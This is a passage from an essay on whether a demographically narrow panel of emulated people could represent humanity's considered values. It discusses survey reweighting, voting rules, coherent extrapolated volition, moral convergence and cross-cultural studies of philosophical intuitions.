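| Westerners | Others | Error before reweighting, gap of 0.59 | Error before reweighting, gap of 0.05 | Effective size after reweighting |
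| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 13 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 26 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 63 |
| 12 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Going from 4 non-Western members to 20 reduces the original error by only a fifth, but it makes the reweighted panel's effective sample size five times as large. Adding non-Western members is therefore much more useful if the organizers intend to reweight.

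Surveys that try to represent the whole world lose a lot of information when their results are reweighted. Hadfield and Konya examined seven rounds of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's consultations about AI. A typical round had about 1,075 participants, but reweighting by country, gender and age reduced the effective sample size to 189. Reweighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduced it to about 96, because online surveys reach few rural people.

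An effective size of 5 is also the best case, because Kish's measure counts only the extra randomness that unequal weights introduce. The measure assumes that the weights are unrelated to people's answers, according to *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting surveys. Meng's measure also counts any remaining bias, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains. The 96-to-4 panel would have an effective size of 5 only if its four non-Western members were like random draws from the rest of humanity.

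They might well not be. If all four were English-speaking graduates whose views on divorce were halfway between those of Australians and Pakistanis, reweighting would cut the error only from 0.51 to 0.26. The remaining error would also be harder to notice, because the weighted panel would match humanity's mix of Westerners and others.

A 2016 election poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times had a mild version of this problem. Its sample included a 19-year-old black man from Illinois who supported Trump. Young black men were scarce in the sample, so the pollsters sometimes gave him 30 times the weight of the average respondent. He alone could put Trump's support among black voters above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) reports that his effect on the overall result was much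 smaller, often less than a point. It also mentions another heavily weighted young black man who supported Hillary Clinton. On the 96-to-4 panel, by contrast, each non-Western member would carry 22% of the total weight, so one person's change of mind could move a yes/no result by 22 points.

Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, recommends a statistical model instead of simple weights. The model estimates a group's opinion partly from its own members and partly from people who resemble them in other ways, then combines the estimates according to each group's share of the population. This limits any one person's influence. But Gelman warns that the model can't correct for members who hold unusual views for people of their background. With only four non-Western members on the panel, the model might also rely heavily on the Westerners' answers to estimate non-Western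 opinion, which would bring back some of the original skew.

Weighting cannot represent a group with no members on the panel. If a group forms 0.5% of a large scanned pool, the chance that a random panel of 100 includes none of its members is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a panel of about 600. A group this rare in the pool could still be a large part of humanity, as Africans are, though they supply at most 1% of the samples in leading psychology journals. Organizers could reserve places for such a group if the pool contains any of its members.

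### Averages, votes and vetoes

How much a skew distorts the conclusion depends on how the panel decides. An average includes the whole error, while the outcome of a majority vote changes only if the error moves the vote share across 50%.

| Illustrative proposal | Westerners in favour | Others in favour | 96-to-4 panel | Humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 40% | 59% | 42% |
| B | 95% | 65% | 94% | 69% |

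The panel's error is larger on proposal B, at 25 points compared with 17 on proposal A, but it reverses the outcome only on A. Someone who only wanted to know which side had a majority could ignore the error on B, but it would matter for estimating how many people would object, because the panel would put the figure at 6% when it was really 31%.

Reweighting the votes would give the four non-Western members 88 of 100 votes. Any three of them could then outvote everybody else, and if the four split evenly, the 96 Western members would decide. The Western members probably wouldn't accept this arrangement, and probably shouldn't, because the four might be unlike the billions of people they represented.

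A rule requiring near-unanimity can protect an underrepresented group only if the group has enough members on the panel to block a proposal. Suppose 99.9% of Westerners and 30% of other people would accept a proposal, which means that about 38% of humanity would. On the 96-to-4 panel, it would almost certainly pass whether the rule required a simple majority or 90 votes, because the four non-Western members are too few to block it. If everyone had to agree, it would pass less than 1% of the time. But if the panel had no non-Western members, it would pass unanimously about 90% of the time.

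Full unanimity is also a very demanding rule. If 99% of people everywhere accepted a proposal, a random panel of 100 would accept it unanimously only 37% of the time. Because one member could block something that nearly everyone wants, the rule suits only decisions where doing nothing is fairly safe, such as whether to take an irreversible step that could wait.

A panel may agree easily and still not speak for humanity. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree more with each other tend to have values further from the rest of the world's, though the link is weak. A panel drawn from one such country might quickly agree unanimously on views that few people elsewhere hold.

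These calculations assume that members vote as they think, but research on juries suggests that members who are alone in their view may not. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), which ruled out criminal juries of fewer than six people, Justice Harry Blackmun cited evidence that people in a minority stick to their position more often when at least one other person supports them. If 10% of a community holds a view, 28% of random 12-person juries will include nobody who holds it, and only 34% will include at least two people who do. A group that makes up 0.5% of the pool has about a 9% chance of having at least two members on a random panel of 100.

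The decision rule can also affect what people say before they vote. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert put 470 Americans into 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimous vote. Each group had to choose the "most just" principle for redistributing income and set a poverty line, knowing its choice would affect how much money its members took home. The researchers transcribed the discussions, which averaged 25 minutes, and counted words about children, family, the poor and the needy, subjects women tend to prioritize more than men.

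Under majority rule, women raised these subjects more often when the group had more women. Men's references shifted similarly, and the groups made decisions that were more generous to the poor. Unanimity partly protected women when they were outnumbered, but it gave outnumbered men the same protection, so women gained less from being in the majority. All the participants were white Americans talking briefly to strangers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a panel that works together for centuries. But the experiment is good evidence that a group's make-up and its voting rule can jointly affect which concerns people discuss.

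A panel can't choose an option that nobody raises, whatever decision rule it uses. Suppose one in ten non-Western people would think of a particular option, and no Westerner would. The chance that four random non-Western members would all miss it is 66%, while for 88 members it is about 1 in 10,000. Reweighting wouldn't help, because it only changes how much each existing answer counts. But this may be the easiest problem to reduce, since organizers could collect proposals from the billions of people who never joined the pool.

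### Conclusions that would hold up

If most people in every group favour the same side, a panel will favour that side too, whatever its mix of groups, as long as the members chosen from each group are typical of it. The same can be true of rankings. In the trolley experiment, people in all 42 countries ranked the three dilemmas in the same order, so any mix of those people would have produced the same ranking, though the approval rates would have depended on the mix.

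Other comparisons, such as rankings of places, may be less safe, because a survey's bias may not affect every place equally. Bradley and colleagues found that in March 2021 the Facebook survey's ranking of American states by vaccination barely matched the true one, with a correlation of 0.31, although this rose to 0.78 by May. A panel's estimate of which countries would object most to its conclusions could be wrong in the same way.

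To find out whether every group agrees, organizers could count each group's votes separately, but each group would need more than a handful of members. Even if half of all non-Western people opposed a proposal, four chosen at random would all support it one time in 16.

Someone outside the panel could instead start from its vote and calculate how large a gap in opinion would put humanity's majority on the other side. If 80% of a 96-to-4 panel said yes, Westerners would have to be at least 36 points more favourable than everyone else, since 0.84 × 36 is about 30, the number of points between 80% and 50%. Gaps that large exist, but surveys suggest they are unusual outside subjects such as sex, religion and family. If only 55% of the panel said yes, a gap of 6 points would reverse the result.

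## Whether deliberation would remove the skew

Surveys and experiments record what people think now. A panel would report what its members think after long study and argument, so to judge it fairly, we should compare its views with what everyone else would think after the same process. The two-group error formula still works if considered values replace present opinions.

In the earlier example about divorce, with Australia standing in for the West and Pakistan for everyone else, a 96-to-4 panel was wrong by 0.50. If reflection moved the Australians' average rating from 0.74 to 0.80 and the Pakistanis' from 0.15 to 0.70, the error would fall to 0.08. If it moved them to 0.90 and 0.10 instead, the error would rise to 0.67. If both groups became more accepting by an average of 0.10, the error would stay at 0.50.

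Today's gaps between populations are therefore a good guide to a panel's error only if reflection leaves them about the same size. Nobody has tested this by having two whole populations debate morality for years, so people who disagree about it rely heavily on theory.

### Convergence

The most optimistic view is that a narrow panel would do little harm, because deliberation would bring people together from wherever they started. It has four premises:

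1. People disagree about morality mainly because they lack information, time or arguments, or because they reason badly.
2. Deliberation can supply what they lack.
3. People who had it would reach the same answers.
4. They would be willing to act on those answers.

Moral disagreement may often come from ignorance. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will aim at the same good, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Limits on thinking can also cause disagreement. *Bounded Morality* (2026) argues that people with identical values may still disagree if one takes more beings into account and another traces the consequences further ahead. Emulated people with centuries to think would have less need to choose between considering more beings and looking further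 ahead.

Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so they have reason to expect that careful inquirers will eventually agree, though so far these inquirers have not. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that no list of values would satisfy even all the experts, such as moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists. This is only weak evidence against convergence, since each expert has had just a few decades to think. But many of them also had similar educations, which should have made agreement easier.

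The best-known proposal based on the hope of convergence is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in an important sense he wants box B. The AI would make far more ambitious predictions of this kind about every living person and act where the predicted wishes agreed.

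The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Where people's wishes conflicted, the AI would leave their options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everybody would probably want protection from a murderous AI but not the same pizza toppings, so the AI would leave the toppings alone.

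Yudkowsky hoped for convergence without counting on it, and thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to find. He also took seriously the possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. CEV is therefore no argument for starting from a few scanned Californians. One questioner suggested that a rare group's vision might be the best goal, and might be what most people would want once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI is supposed to work out what people would want once they were wise enough. If the questioner was right, extrapolating everybody would reach the same result without anyone having to pick the group in advance.

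Other writers doubt that deliberation would uncover many shared values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical pattern will develop. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and allows for a messy collection of people with different goals.

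Forethought explains why present agreement may be misleading. People with very different outlooks all value health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. But with very advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which nobody wants anything in particular, and the second might regard that as a disaster. Surveys that find broad agreement on basic goods therefore can't show whether the agreement would last.

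Even true moral beliefs might not change what people do. Forethought thinks that if realism is correct, the moral truth would probably strike most people as very strange. Some would prefer not to learn it if believing it would make them act on it. If believing it wouldn't make them act, they might accept it and carry on as before, just as many people think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

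### Dependence on the starting point

According to a less hopeful view, a narrow panel would reach a well-argued version of the values it began with. This needs three premises:

1. People work out what they value by testing principles against their own moral intuitions.
2. Those intuitions differ between societies.
3. Information and argument remove only some of the differences.

The procedure in the first premise is called reflective equilibrium, and the philosopher John Rawls made it famous. As *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it, a person begins with spontaneous judgements, such as "it is wrong to push somebody off a bridge", and keeps those that survive calm and informed thought. They then look for principles that explain these judgements, and check both against what they know about the world. When something doesn't fit, they revise whichever part seems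 least secure, and continue until everything fits.

Two people can follow this procedure correctly and reach different conclusions. Suppose two panel members discuss the family that ate its dog. One is more confident that harmless acts are never wrong than that the family did wrong, so she dismisses her disgust. The other is more confident that the family did wrong, so he rejects the principle about harm. Both now have consistent views, but they disagree more firmly than before.

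Some relativists go further and conclude that neither is mistaken. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) summarizes their argument that we should not fault people from another culture, because we would probably judge as they do if we had grown up there. This reasoning is too quick, since someone raised in medieval Europe would probably have believed that bad air caused plague, and would have been wrong. Still, the argument gives a panel good reason to be suspicious when its conclusions match its members' upbringing.

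The philosopher Stephen Stich has long raised a related worry about philosophy. Philosophers often treat intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence for or against a theory, and in *Knowledge, intuition, and culture* Stich explains why it would matter if those intuitions varied between cultures. If philosophers in one society build a theory to fit their own intuitions, equally careful philosophers elsewhere might build a different one.

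How much the starting point matters depends partly on what morality is. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes six possibilities. The post is not about panels, so the table's right-hand column is an inference.

| Dai's possibility | What it would mean for a narrow panel |
| --- | --- |
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share them | The starting point would matter little, given enough time and skill |
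| Such facts exist, but they motivate only part of each mind | Members would share moral values with everyone else but keep personal ones as well |
| There are no such facts, but there are right ways to turn vague feelings into definite preferences | Members could make no mistakes and still reach different values from other people |
| There are no right ways, but each person's reflection settles on one result | The panel's make-up could largely decide the outcome |
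| Reflection is unstable, and a cup of coffee or the order of the arguments can change where it ends | The same panel might reach a different conclusion if it started again |
| There are no facts about what is rational either | Nobody could show that one panel had reasoned better than another |

Only the first possibility clearly makes a narrow panel safe. But people might still converge under some of the others, because human minds are alike in many ways. Commenters on the post suggested that humans might agree with each other after reflection even if aliens would not, and Forethought allows for this too.

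Forethought doubts that shared human psychology is enough to make people agree after reflection. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that no human has yet had. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, such as how much weight to give an intuition when it conflicts with a simpler theory. Small differences that barely matter at first could leave them far apart after long reflection. Emulated people could diverge even more because they could modify their own minds, and Forethought thinks people who began very much alike might end up with little in common.

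If reflection changes people's views at random, however, recruiting more widely would not solve the problem. Even a perfectly representative panel could reach conclusions far from those humanity would have reached, so organizers would need several independent panels to see how much their conclusions differed.

Emulation would allow a test for this. With the members' consent, someone could copy a panel and give each copy the same arguments in a different order. If the copies reached different conclusions, those conclusions would partly reflect luck. Agreement would not prove them right, since the copies share the same upbringing. A better test of convergence would use panels from different societies. Both experiments would create new people, with interests of their own, just to answer a question about method.

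### Whether a WEIRD skew could be an improvement

Some people might want the panel to be unrepresentative. They could argue as follows:

1. Some moral values are better than others.
2. Schooling, or life in a society that protects individual rights, tends to produce better ones.
3. People who start with better values are more likely to finish with them.

The argument has force, because few readers would want defenders of slavery to have seats on the panel in proportion to their numbers. Forethought accepts that prevailing views on matters such as slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved over the last few hundred years. Educated people may also know more of the relevant facts and be more used to following an argument.

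But the people who judge this argument also benefit from it. Forethought points out that whatever produced modern Western values also produced the people who now admire them. Values have by definition trended towards the present ones, so anyone who looks back will tend to see progress. Forethought suggests that if China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic, and the people who held them might feel just as sure that things had improved.

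The record also looks worse by some other moral standards. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might count the fall in family size as an enormous loss, because so many people who could have had good lives were never born.

Still, every group judges its own values, even a panel with members from everywhere. Rights-based values may be better than others, but the objection shows that approval from people who already hold them is poor evidence of this. Comparing AI models against human-rights charters can't settle the question either, because such comparisons assume the charters' standard is right.

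A fairer test would use a standard that people on both sides accepted before they knew the result. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both could agree to have it weigh the experimental evidence. Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to al-Qaeda programmers who wonder how to advise an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. He might take only advice that would also be good for them, such as to distrust his present opinions and to include the whole world. Someone confident in liberal values might likewise ask which rule for choosing a panel they would want their opponents to adopt.

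Organizers could perhaps select for good reasoning without selecting for particular goals. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes CEV for still judging correctness by what humanity would want. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which help people achieve almost any aim. Accuracy and competence are easier to check than values. But if organizers took the highest scorers in the world, they would probably get a Western and secular panel, because schooling correlates with Western values and, as Dai warned in the 2025 exchange about uploads, philosophical competence correlates with atheism. Choosing the most competent candidates within each society would avoid some of that skew, though a badly designed test could still penalize people who reason well in unfamiliar terms.

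### Intuitions about knowledge in 23 countries

Research prompted by Stich's worry has produced some of the best evidence on whether philosophical intuitions vary. Many philosophers once thought that knowledge is true belief with good justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that seem to refute this.

In one such case, Paul Jones's wife Mary has not come home. He phones a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is a different Mary Jones, but by coincidence his wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. Paul has good reason to believe that his wife is in hospital, and she is, but most philosophers would say that he doesn't know it.

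In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stich reported that people's judgements about such cases differed between cultures. They argued that if this was right, it would undermine important projects in the theory of knowledge. Three other teams later failed to find the differences. Stich then helped to test the idea on a larger scale. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all shared the philosophers' intuition in at least some cases.

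*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) tested the story about Paul on 2,838 people in 23 countries, using 17 languages. The intuition was again widespread, but where people lived still affected how likely they were to have it. On the most direct question, the odds of denying that Paul knew were 3.7 times as high for British participants as for comparable French ones. If half of the French participants denied it, about 79% of the British would too.

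*A Large Multilab Cross-Cultural Conceptual Replication of Turri et al. (2015)* tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to credit someone with knowledge in an ordinary case than in a Gettier case. The size of this difference varied by story, which suggests that people were also responding to details unrelated to knowledge.

These results weaken the case that the outcome depends on the starting point, because its most famous example turned out to be mostly wrong. Other reported effects of background on philosophical intuitions may be equally fragile. A commenter on *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a Daily Nous discussion of experimental philosophy, wrote that many such findings had failed to replicate, although some had held up well.

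But the Gettier studies have limits. Machery and colleagues excluded about a fifth of their participants, mostly for misunderstanding the story or thinking Paul's belief was unjustified. Nine of the 24 sites tested only students, and the only Bedouin group had 21 people. People who agree about whether Paul knew where his wife was can also disagree about whether she may divorce him. The large surveys and experiments on moral questions did find differences, and the failure to replicate the 2001 result is no reason to dismiss them.

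In the 2017 study, people who did well on a test full of tempting wrong answers were more likely to share the philosophers' intuition. This might mean that careful thinkers converge, or that people who resemble philosophers in one way also resemble them in others. Machery and colleagues note that earlier research had not found that reflection changes people's judgements about such cases.

### Trained philosophers and deliberative polls

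Practice in moral reasoning may not remove the effects of background, since even professional philosophers' judgements seem to vary with their native language. Vaesen, Peterson and Van Bezooijen (2013), in *The Reliability of Armchair Intuitions*, surveyed 573 trained philosophers in one study and 203 in another. Native speakers of English made different judgements about knowledge from native speakers of Dutch, German or Swedish, even though all of these philosophers came from a fairly narrow part of the world and had studied much the same subject.

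Training does not remove the effects of wording either. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other academics trolley dilemmas in different orders, and described the same choice about a deadly disease in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The order and wording influenced philosophers at least as much as they influenced the other academics. The effects were no smaller among experts on these problems, or among people who had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case.

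This weakens the hope that philosophical skill alone would correct a panel. It also lends some support to Dai's suggestion that the order of arguments could change the conclusions people reach through reflection. But the philosophers were reacting to short scenarios in a survey. Their published views, which they develop over years and defend against critics, may be more stable, and a panel's work would be more like developing those views than answering a survey.

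Deliberative polls give ordinary people more time to consider an issue. Organizers survey a random sample of a population, give participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. The organizers then repeat the survey. James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised the method, has helped run such polls in many countries.

In 2005 more than 200 residents of Zeguo, a township in eastern China, considered which of 30 public works to build. Fishkin, He, Luskin and Siu (2010) report in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* that support for sewage treatment rose, and the local government acted on the results. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (2017), by Fishkin and colleagues, describes two polls in rural eastern Uganda on resettlement, population pressure and other subjects. Many participants had little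 schooling, but their opinions changed substantially and they could explain why.

These polls are good evidence that people outside the West, including people with little education, can deliberate well, which undermines one excuse for leaving them off a panel. They are much weaker evidence that deliberation makes the views of different populations converge, because each poll compares a population's views only with its own earlier views. Residents of Zeguo could change their minds about sewage without their views becoming any closer to those of people in Denmark.

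A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could hold the same deliberative poll on divorce or euthanasia in Australia and Pakistan and see whether the gap between the two countries' answers shrank. People from both countries would need to write the briefing materials, since otherwise participants might only converge on the organizers' opinions. Even a clear result would only show the effect of a few days of discussion rather than centuries, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

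### Two reasons to want a representative panel

People from different societies can contribute considerations that the others would miss, and their presence can give everyone else grounds to accept the result. Convergence affects these two reasons for including them in different ways.

If any group with enough time would find every important argument and weigh it in the same way, a panel that left people out would take longer but eventually reach the right answer. Varied contributions would then matter less, though they would still help, because the panel might stop before it had encountered every argument that could persuade it. But if a group's conclusions depend on where its members start, the people left out would have weighed the arguments differently, and no amount of extra time would make up for their absence.

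Even if convergence is true, people outside the panel still need to accept its conclusions. Suppose an all-American panel deliberates for a century and reaches the correct view of euthanasia. A sceptic in Lahore sees that a group of Americans has endorsed an opinion that many Americans already held. A panel that had only found better arguments for its prejudices could publish much the same report. The sceptic can check the panel's logic, as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author, but has to judge the panel's moral premises by the intuitions that are in dispute.

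Successful deliberation might even make a panel's conclusions harder for outsiders to accept. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how difficult it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who now exists. Forethought imagines explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. As a panel's views moved further from ordinary opinion, outsiders would be less able to judge those views on their merits and would have to rely more on whether they trusted the panel.

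Arbital defends counting everyone partly on these grounds. Extrapolating only one's friends' values would be unfair to everybody else, and people left out may oppose the project or try to seize control of it. "Everyone now alive" is also a simple boundary that rivals could settle on. That boundary includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no power to object.

A commenter on the Arbital page disputes that equal weight is an obvious rule. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also take influence from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, which could cause the conflict that equal weights are meant to prevent. This is a fair objection to treating equality as neutral, but it does less to justify a panel that leaves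 out most countries. Such a panel would have to explain its choice to billions of people instead of a few thousand.

If people's values never fully converge, the panel would have to negotiate as well as inquire. Forethought thinks compromise is a more likely route to a very good future than universal agreement. For example, most people might turn the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, while a small group of utilitarians used the other reachable galaxies. A group with nobody on the panel could hardly make such a deal, however good the arguments for giving it a share.

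Having members from everywhere would not guarantee that people accept the panel either. A foreign organization might have chosen the members, and after a century of argument they might seem like strangers at home. Yudkowsky suggests that wishes present people can't understand should count for much more as warnings against an action than as reasons to do something new. A panel that adopted this rule could ask humanity to delay an irreversible step even if its conclusions seemed strange, but it would have to persuade people outside the panel before anyone acted on its positive plans.
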